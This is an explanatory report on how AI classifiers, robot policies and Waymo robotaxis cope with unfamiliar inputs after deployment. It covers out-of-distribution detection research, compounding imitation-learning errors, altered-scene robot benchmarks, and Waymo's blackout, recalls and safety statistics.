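The hypothesis suggests that a classifier that recognises familiar objects better should also be better at detecting when their features are missing. Results on older benchmarks fit this. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compiles AUROC figures for a decade of methods. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, plain softmax scored 57.7% and OpenMax 57.6%. A carefully trained classifier using its maximum logit as the score reached 83.0%, and the best method, which also trained on artificial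 unknown objects, reached 83.6%. Most of the improvement therefore required no special detection method. Enevoldsen and colleagues also describe earlier findings that progress in detecting novel categories accompanied higher accuracy on the known ones.

### Evidence that the last layer suppresses

Rabinowitz and colleagues looked for information that is in the representation but missing from the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, and for each category many of the weights are close to zero. For example, an open cargo bed helps distinguish kinds of truck, so its weight for "tank" may be tiny. A robotic carrier with tracks and a cargo bed can then have a high logit for "tank", because the bed barely lowers it. The representation still contains the combination of tracks and bed.

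Their method, COSTARR, uses both kinds of information. It joins the raw features F to the same features multiplied one by one by the winning category's weights, and compares the result C with its average μ over correctly classified training examples of that category. With λ for the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

S = λ × ½ × (1 + cos(C, μ))

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The robotic carrier would have a high λ but a lower cosine than a real tank. Because the method works on a finished network, engineers can add it without changing the weights.

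The researchers tested it on five networks trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For unknown objects they used several collections, including NINCO, which is designed to exclude ImageNet's categories. The table gives overall accuracy on a mixture of ImageNet and NINCO pictures, with thresholds set beforehand on other pictures. PostMax, the strongest earlier method, divides the largest logit by the overall size of the representation.

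| Network | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 70.7% | 69.2% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 73.4% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| ViT-H | 73.7% | 72.1% | 74.9% | 78.0% |
| Hiera-H | 74.4% | 72.3% | 75.8% | 78.8% |

COSTARR did best on every network, though by only a tenth of a point on ConvNeXtV2-H. The choice of network mattered at least as much, since Hiera-H with the simple maximum probability was more accurate than ResNet-50 with COSTARR. More than a third of the pictures in this test showed unknown objects, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many alarms would be correct where unknown objects are rare.

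The evidence that the suppressed features themselves make the difference is weaker for newer networks. The researchers also tested versions that used similarity alone, and scored them on a measure that combines correct recognition with rejection of unknowns. On Hiera-H and NINCO, a version that used only the weighted features scored 0.807, and one that also used the raw features scored 0.809. On the older ResNet-50, the difference was much larger, with scores of 0.365 and 0.690.

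Mislabelled test sets make such comparisons harder. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a study that found known ImageNet categories in 59.5% of the pictures in one popular collection meant to contain only unknown categories, and in 20% of those in another, Textures. A detector that correctly accepts a familiar object is marked wrong, so part of the measured failure comes from errors in the tests.

### Whether detectors answer the right question

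Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better detection scores cannot overcome every limit. Logit-based scores test whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and distance-based scores test whether an input's representation is unusual. Neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution.

One of their experiments shows how much of the information needed to detect an unfamiliar input can be lost before any detection score is computed. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because the task had not required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better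 than chance.

To estimate how much information a representation contains, the researchers trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and novel objects, although a real detector would not have the novel examples. With a very large network pretrained on pictures from the internet, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of unknown objects was still more than five percentage points short of perfect. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, which is somewhat too strong because they did not try a more flexible classifier, which might find differences that the linear one missed.

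A detector can also fail to use information that the representation contains. When the researchers used novel examples to select the most relevant directions in the representation, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of novel objects made detection worse on others, so engineers can't reliably choose directions without knowing what will appear.

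Scores based on uncertainty can flag familiar inputs as novel and also miss inputs that are novel. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, which makes a model unsure about a familiar picture. The scores could hardly separate these photographs from unknown objects, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across tests of 14 image networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average.

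The researchers tried the same scores on a language classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The scores missed at least 92% of the inputs from two other text collections. One of these, SNLI, poses the same task with sentences from another source. If the classifier answers those correctly, missing them does no harm, so the result is better evidence of how well the scores detect a new source than of how well they detect errors.

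Li, Lu and colleagues point out that developers design and train a model to give the same answer in sun and snow, and that the better they succeed, the less its outputs can reveal that snow has fallen. The aims of giving consistent answers and detecting change conflicted directly when the researchers trained a network to give low-confidence answers for a varied collection of outside images. It became better at detecting most kinds of novel object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

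Another remedy is to add a category for "anything else", which requires training examples of other things. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Collecting more training data does not always make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Some methods measure how much a model's answer could still change with more data, for example by comparing several separately trained copies. This uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, even if the data contain nothing about the unfamiliar object. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, one such method became worse at detecting unfamiliar objects as the researchers added examples of familiar ones.

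An existing detector that catches only some novel objects can still be worth having if its alarms are easy to check. Li, Lu and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally improves detection and that simple scores remain competitive with elaborate ones. They also find that existing methods fall well short of what the representations allow. COSTARR is consistent with this finding, since it shows that a score can recover information that other scores miss.

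### What familiar data cannot settle

A detector could instead estimate how common an input is in the training distribution and flag rare ones. Li, Lu and colleagues explain why this also falls short. What an operator wants is a ratio:

(how likely the input is among novel things) / (how likely it is among familiar things)

The evidence that an input is novel depends on the ratio of its likelihood among novel inputs to its likelihood among familiar ones, and familiar data supply only the denominator. Suppose familiar sensor readings follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Readings of −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a perfect model of the familiar data treats them alike. But a reading of 2 is about seven times as likely among novel inputs as among familiar ones, while a reading of −2 is about 400 times less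 likely. A detector that flagged only high readings would therefore do better than one that flagged both extremes, but there is no way to tell this from the familiar data alone.

A similar argument applies to any detector built from familiar data alone. The same training data are consistent with the detector flagging every novel object or none of them, so the data cannot guarantee that it catches any. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, by Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, states that no algorithm at the time had a theoretical guarantee of detecting novel categories under general assumptions.

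Guarantees need some extra knowledge about deployment. Suppose engineers know that a share α of the inputs is novel, and that familiar inputs look as they did before and cause false alarms at a rate a. If the system flags a share q of all inputs, then its detection rate is

d = [ q − (1 − α) × a ] / α

If 10% of inputs are novel (α) and the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs (a) and 14% of all inputs (q), it is catching 95% of the novel objects. Engineers can calculate this without labelling any of those objects. The method becomes impractical when novelty is rare. If one input in 1,000 is novel, a detector that catches every novel object flags 5.095% of inputs, and one that catches none flags 4.995%. In a sample of about 47,500 pictures, random variation is typically as large as this difference, so engineers would need many times that number to tell the two detectors apart.

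### What an alarm is worth

When an alarm sounds, the system can decline to answer, stop, or hand the decision to a person. Which is best depends on what each outcome costs. Let a right answer gain g, a wrong one lose c, and abstaining be worth v. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is better on average when

p × g − (1 − p) × c > v, or p > (c + v) / (g + c)

Kang and colleagues used a gain of 1 for a right answer, a loss of 4 for a wrong one and a value of 0 for abstaining, so a system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If the loss for a wrong answer were 99, the threshold would be 99%. Abstaining can also do harm. If it carried a loss of 2, the original threshold would fall from 80% to 40%.

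The rule works only if p is accurate, and p is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs. The detector assigned the uncrewed vehicle a 99.2% probability of being a tank, which is above even the stricter limit, although none of the classes available to it was correct.

Kang and colleagues tried to make networks abstain by default when inputs are unfamiliar. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer and for abstaining, where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common categories, always choosing the same category earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network whose outputs drift towards the average rewards will abstain. In tests on four data sets, the networks abstained more often as the pictures became less familiar, and they earned more than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained. On familiar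 pictures, both kinds of network earned similar amounts. The comparison mainly shows the effect of training for the right decision, since the ordinary classifiers had no threshold for rejecting doubtful answers. The researchers do not expect their method to beat specialised ones, and it offers no protection when an unfamiliar object has strongly familiar features.

The rarity of novel inputs also limits what an alarm should trigger. If only 1.9% of alarms are real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in a real case is more than about 54 times the burden of responding. A second check may easily meet this condition. Hein and colleagues suggest switching to other sensors or asking a doctor to check a medical diagnosis. Stopping a machine is harder to justify unless the possible accident is severe.

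Handing over to a person becomes less practical as the number of alarms grows. At the rates in the example, a camera that supplies one picture a second would produce about 183 alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds, and three or four of the 183 would be real. One person could hardly examine each alarm properly, let alone help several machines remotely. The person may also need more time than the situation allows. A robot arm in a fenced cell can usually wait with its motors off, but an aircraft has to keep flying while someone works out what is in the picture.

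## Robots whose errors lead to more unfamiliar situations

A robot's actions affect what its camera shows next, whereas the vehicle detector's next picture is the same whether or not it labels a truck correctly. If a robot arm closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left, it may knock over a cup, and the training data may contain no fallen cups. The policy is then more likely to output another wrong action, which can lead to a situation even less like those in the training data.

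The calculations for classifiers compared two fixed distributions, P and Q. For a robot, Q depends on the policy, so developers can't sample from Q until they have a policy to run.

### How small errors add up

Many robots learn their policy by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times, and a training program adjusts the policy's weights until its actions nearly match theirs. Let ε be the share of steps on which the policy chooses a different action from the human expert, in situations that the expert reached. A test on demonstrations not used in training measures ε, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low ε does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own.

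Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If the robot met only familiar situations, it would make 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes on average.

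A simple case reaches the limit of 10. A robot with an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could have a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance of one afterwards. If that mistake puts the robot in a situation it never recovers from, it receives the full penalty on all 100 steps, so the expected total penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

If the risk is instead 0.001 at every step, and the robot still never recovers from a mistake, it makes about 4.9 mistakes per run on average. About 90% of runs contain no mistakes, and the rest average about 51. A developer who watched ten runs would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes.

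The bound counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a robot that presses buttons. The position of a gripper is never exactly right, so the size of the error matters too. If the policy and the physics together multiply any deviation by 1.1 at each step, a deviation of 0.01 mm grows to about 14 cm after 100 steps. If they multiply it by 0.9 instead, a new error of 0.01 mm at every step never adds up to more than 0.1 mm.

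Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable for a smooth, deterministic policy that learns from demonstrations alone. It can happen even if disturbances die away without any control and the expert's control is stable. The demonstrations can fit two different physical systems, and a policy that imitates the expert well may destabilise one of them. The proof uses tasks constructed for the purpose, so it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

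The same paper offers some ways to limit errors. The demonstrations can cover a wide enough spread of situations, or the policy can output a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, and carry it out before using a new picture. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both approaches. However, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the physical system is unstable by itself, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in errors.

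### Corrections where the robot goes wrong

More demonstrations of perfect driving teach a policy little about getting back onto the road. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to collect the missing examples. Developers train a policy on the expert's demonstrations and let it control the robot. The expert supplies the correct action for each situation the robot reaches. The developers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy and repeat the process.

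The benefit depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most

u × T × ε′ + a constant

where ε′ is the lowest average error rate that a single policy can achieve over the situations collected in all the rounds. If ε′ is 0.001 and the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 3, the part that grows with the length of the task is 0.3 after 100 steps, compared with 10 in the original bound. If the robot drops a glass, no expert can repair the mistake, and u may be as large as T. The growth is then quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training.

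Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve an ordinary imitation policy, because the laps were all very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each of which added one lap, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the ordinary policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to escape from one.

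Each round of DAgger changes the weights, so it has to take place before developers freeze the policy. The corrections also cover only the mistakes that the policy makes in the training environment. On a more slippery floor, the same policy would take the robot into different situations, and the developers would have to run further rounds there. (Some robots continue learning after deployment, which raises separate problems.)

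*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that compounding errors are not always the main reason for failure. The researchers trained policies in simulation to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. With only 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, the policy did best when it took four actions for each new picture, which gave errors fewer chances to build up. With 200 or more, it did best when it used a new picture after every action, and further demonstrations changed this only slightly.

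Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections, with 40 demonstrations each, mostly fixed missed insertions and screwing failures, but some policies still lined up the leg repeatedly without ever inserting it. The experts in those demonstrations relied on what they had done earlier, while the policy received only the last two images. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies with a longer memory and frequent new images succeeded in up to 93.2% of attempts, versus 90.6% for the best policy with a short memory.

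Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) agree in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that chunks reduce compounding errors, but find that chunks also help in other ways, partly by acting like an average of several models. The disadvantage is that a robot does not react to anything new during a chunk, which can last up to a second. Neither study tested what happens when the scene or the physics changes after training.

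### Tests with altered scenes

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as placing a bottle in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by tiny changes in where the objects start. They changed the appearance and position of objects, the wording of instructions, the task and the surroundings.

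Three robot models that had succeeded in over 90% of standard tests nearly always failed when objects were moved or the task changed. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and the older π0 never did. When the researchers removed the target bottle, the arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movements. The models had evidently learned to use the bottle's usual position as a shortcut.

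*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of three of the models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
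| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Extra or moved objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

The results for the starting pose are the most relevant to compounding errors, because an arm that starts in a new pose is in much the same situation as one that has drifted away from the demonstrations. These models often could not recover.

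A second camera on the robot's wrist made OpenVLA-OFT much less sensitive to changes in the main camera. A version without it succeeded only 16.8% of the time after such changes. The models also tolerated new wording, but this is weak evidence that they follow instructions. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks, and when the instruction named a different object, it usually still went for the original one. Combined changes also lowered the success rate more than their separate effects would predict. For instance, if two changes each halved the success rate, together they would reduce it to less than a quarter of its original value.

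Fei and colleagues then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, on which the best of the ten models scored 69.6%. They trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its score with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. *E0.5* (2026), which trains a model to predict the future geometry of a scene, reports 88.8% on the whole benchmark and 83.7% with new starting poses, without further training on the altered scenes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall and 96.2% with new starting poses, although changed viewpoints remained difficult. But progress is uneven. Another recent model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.8% of the standard tasks and 80.0% of the altered ones.

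A model that scores well on one set of changes may score poorly on another. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances, including false position readings and delayed commands, at three strengths each. Across 93,800 runs, the models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without a disturbance and 40% to 63% of the time with one. The best model, π0.5, fell from 97.0% to 62.7%. Under the strongest motion blur, it kept only 0.5% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68%. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average, to about a third of the normal rate.

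### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Broader training can prepare a frozen policy for real places it has never encountered. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on two-armed, wheeled robots in homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets, though they did not always succeed. The company had trained the model on demonstrations from about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The model performed better in new places as the company added training homes, and with about 100 it nearly matched a model that had also trained in the test locations.

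A year earlier, researchers at New York University and their partners had reported an average success rate of 90% in new environments on five simple tasks, such as opening drawers and picking up paper bags. A separate AI model checked whether the robot had succeeded and, if not, had it try again. Retrying lets the robot recover from a mistake, as long as the object is still within reach.

These trials are better evidence about real homes than any simulation, but the developers chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves. The tests of π0.5 also gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, so a robot could score well on a tidying job and still leave a glass on the floor.

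The breadth of the training data probably explains much of the contrast with LIBERO-PRO. In LIBERO, an object's position is a reliable clue because it hardly changes between demonstrations. A policy trained on 100 kitchens cannot rely on the sink being in the same place. Broad early training does not remove the problem entirely, since π0.5 also failed in LIBERO-PRO once the objects were moved far enough.

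### From simulation to hardware

Practice in simulation is inexpensive and breaks nothing, but a simulator only approximates friction, contact and the response of motors. Simulators can also differ from one another. Zeng and colleagues used two for the block-pushing task Push-T, and note that the choice of physics can substantially affect the pushing. Simulators usually pause while the policy computes its next action, whereas a real object keeps moving. In tests by Chen and colleagues, delaying commands reduced the models' success rate to 48% of its normal level on average.

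Suppose a policy has learned in simulation to push a box so that it slides 20 cm on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The distance is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so the same push slides the box 25 cm on a real floor with a coefficient of 0.4. This is a form of concept drift, because the correct push differs between the two floors even though the camera image may look the same.

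To prepare for such differences, developers can randomise the physics. At the start of each practice run, the simulator draws a friction value from a range such as 0.3 to 0.7, and training maximises

the average, over all the friction values drawn, of success(policy, friction)

A policy without memory has to use one push that works tolerably across the range of friction in training, while one with memory can adjust its next push according to how far the box slid the first time, much as Kumar's four-legged robot adjusted its gait. Training would still not have prepared the policy for friction outside that range, such as ice with a coefficient of 0.05, where the original push would send the box two metres.

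In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, steadily widening the range of sizes, weights, friction levels and other conditions. The real hand finished 60% of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones. It could still make most of the moves when it wore a rubber glove or had some of its fingers tied together, although it hadn't trained with either.

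Wang and colleagues note that when a robot plans with a learned world model, prediction errors can build up over the imagined steps, and that the planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

### Changes in the robot's body

A robot's body can change while its surroundings stay the same. If wear shifts the shoulder-angle reading of an 80 cm arm by one degree, the gripper will be about 1.4 cm from the position given in the policy's input. The camera images may still look normal, so a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images could miss the problem.

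Chen and colleagues simulated something similar by adding errors to the reported position of the gripper, which reduced the models' success to 39% of normal on average. The model CogACT did worse with false readings than with none, keeping 41% of its normal success when the gripper's position was wrong and 71% when position readings were missing. TBD-VLA, however, kept only 38% when readings were missing.

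A heavier tool can make an arm sag or respond late. If a policy's training included such corrections, it may close the resulting gap between gripper and object when it uses a new picture after each small movement, but it can't do so partway through a long action chunk. Developers can also vary the load and motor strength during training in simulation, as Kumar and colleagues did. Wear usually develops slowly enough for an operator to measure it, and recalibrating a joint or replacing a gear can restore the robot to the condition it was trained in without changing the model's weights.

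## Driverless cars after release

A robotaxi company can recalibrate its cars at the depot every night, but it cannot control changes on the streets, such as power failures, lane closures and police officers directing traffic in place of the lights. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the best-documented record of how driverless cars cope with these changes, because US regulators publish the defect reports it has to file. Its cars carry passengers in 15 US cities with nobody at the wheel.

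### What makes up a robotaxi

Learned models turn data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the scene, and other models predict where each road user will go next. A planner then chooses a path, weighing progress against caution and applying rules such as stopping at a red light. Engineers write some of these rules by hand. Detailed maps give the positions of lanes and signals, and the company can also use them to keep cars off certain roads.

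A car that is unsure how to proceed contacts a remote assistant. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the assistant sends advice rather than taking the controls, and that the car typically acts on this advice.

Waymo's recall filings describe two ways to change how its cars behave: updating the whole fleet's software and restricting where and when the cars may drive. Between software releases, the fleet resembles the frozen vehicle detector. A mistake by one car changes how the others behave only after engineers respond to it with an update or a restriction.

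### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. Waymo explained three days later, in a blog post titled *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car first sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm its choice. A spike in these requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting on streets that were already jammed.

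Axios reported that tow-truck operators spent hours removing Waymo cars, and that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called the company's chief executive after hearing that some of the cars were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it on Sunday afternoon.

The cars had a sensible rule for dark signals, and Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. A hypothetical example shows how the same system can fail in a large outage. Suppose 1,000 cars each normally need advice once every ten hours, and each request takes an assistant one minute. The cars send 100 requests an hour and ten assistants can answer 600, so hardly any car has to wait.

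In a blackout, each moving car needs advice once an hour. The queue now grows until so many cars are stuck that the rest send only 600 requests an hour:

cars waiting = 1,000 − 600 = 400

average wait = 400 / 600 hours = 40 minutes

On an ordinary day, cars run into difficulty independently, so the ten assistants have six times the capacity they need. In a blackout, every car has the same difficulty at once, so an operator that plans its fallback capacity only for isolated problems will run short. Abstaining also does more harm when more cars are already standing in the road, whereas the earlier rule for when to abstain was based on a fixed level of harm.

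Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles every car separately. Smith also speculates about other causes, including a loss of wireless contact and advice that the cars would not accept. The blackout knocked out cellular networks, and experts told Axios they suspected a broken connection. In its post, Waymo blames the backlog and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

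Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent many of the requests in the next blackout. It would help less after an earthquake, when rubble and damaged roads would cause different problems. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, urged the company to hold disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, disputed that the blackout was an unusual case, saying that "California loses power all the time."

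### School buses and a faulty update

Waymo has also issued a series of recalls. It owns all the affected cars, so it carries out a recall by updating their software or restricting their use. The first three vehicle counts in the table come from filings with the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The November figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

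| Filed | Behaviour | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update, finished in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Driving into flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Interim limits on roads and weather |
| July 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update, finished in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving halted; update in development |
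| November 2026 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | 4,488 | Update, finished in November 2026 |

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces violations of this rule by Waymo's cars to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars were already programmed to move on if they were holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. The release changed how they predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as holding up the bus and drove on while children could still be crossing.

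The older feature had not caused this behaviour until its inputs changed. Replacing the prediction method therefore affected the feature much as a distribution shift would, even though the streets and buses had not changed.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

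The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. It also mentions 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. These tallies can't be used to check the figure of 12 citations because they count something different.

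Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. The agency's query does not mean it has found that the software update failed. The faulty software was on the road for only about three months, and the period since the update is much longer, so more incidents could fall in the later period even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

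At least one of the later cases involved a human mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

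The car initially reacted correctly, but the person responsible for catching its errors introduced one. A better detector might still have prevented the violation, because the car would not have needed to query a person if it had identified the bus with confidence. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause. They have since added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

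### Closed lanes and hand signals

Road works change a street's layout while its map stays the same. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, five of them on a single day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) offers two explanations for such events: the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's update addressed both possibilities and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. The company also improved its handling of planned closures. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

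By autumn, cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers counts eight incidents in the recall documents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

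California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall on 20 November.

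These incidents tend to come in clusters, probably because cars with the same software make the same choice when they meet the same cones. When one human driver misreads a closure, the next may read it correctly, but a fleet can repeat the error until the company notices and intervenes. Shared software also lets a successful correction reach every car within days or weeks, though the school bus and freeway cases show how hard it can be to confirm that a correction has worked.

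The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. A driver who loses sight of an officer has to remember the last instruction and allow for a new one.

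### What the filings leave open

The right remedy depends on whether a car failed to tell two situations apart or told them apart and then chose badly. A new driving rule cannot fix the first problem. Only the flood recall clearly points to one of these problems, and it is the second. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then slowed down but did not stop. Detection had worked at least well enough to flag the possible danger, but the response was wrong. The same day, Waymo narrowed its approved operating conditions to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Such a restriction works without changing the model, provided that forecasts and maps identify the danger in time.

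In the school bus case, the filing attributes the problem to an interaction between two parts of the software but does not state whether either part was learned. For the construction zones, it does not state whether the cars recognised the zones. The public account of the collision at the junction describes only the circumstances. The public record therefore does not establish whether a learned representation or a programmed rule failed in each case, and the recalls cannot show how often frozen weights caused the failures. They do show that a driverless car can recognise an unusual situation and still handle it wrongly.

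### Crash rates and human drivers

Waymo argues that its cars are far safer than human drivers, and the published evidence mostly supports this. The company's latest figure, which Rivers cites, is 95% fewer serious crashes. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a spokesperson claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

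An earlier study by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), explains how the company makes such comparisons. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes per mile driven without a human behind the wheel with rates for human drivers in the same cities, calculated from police records and traffic data. They adjusted for the areas where the robotaxis drove and for human drivers' crashes that weren't reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

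The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison, based on insurance claims across 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were nearly as large in a comparison with people driving recent car models, so the newness of Waymo's cars does not explain most of the difference.

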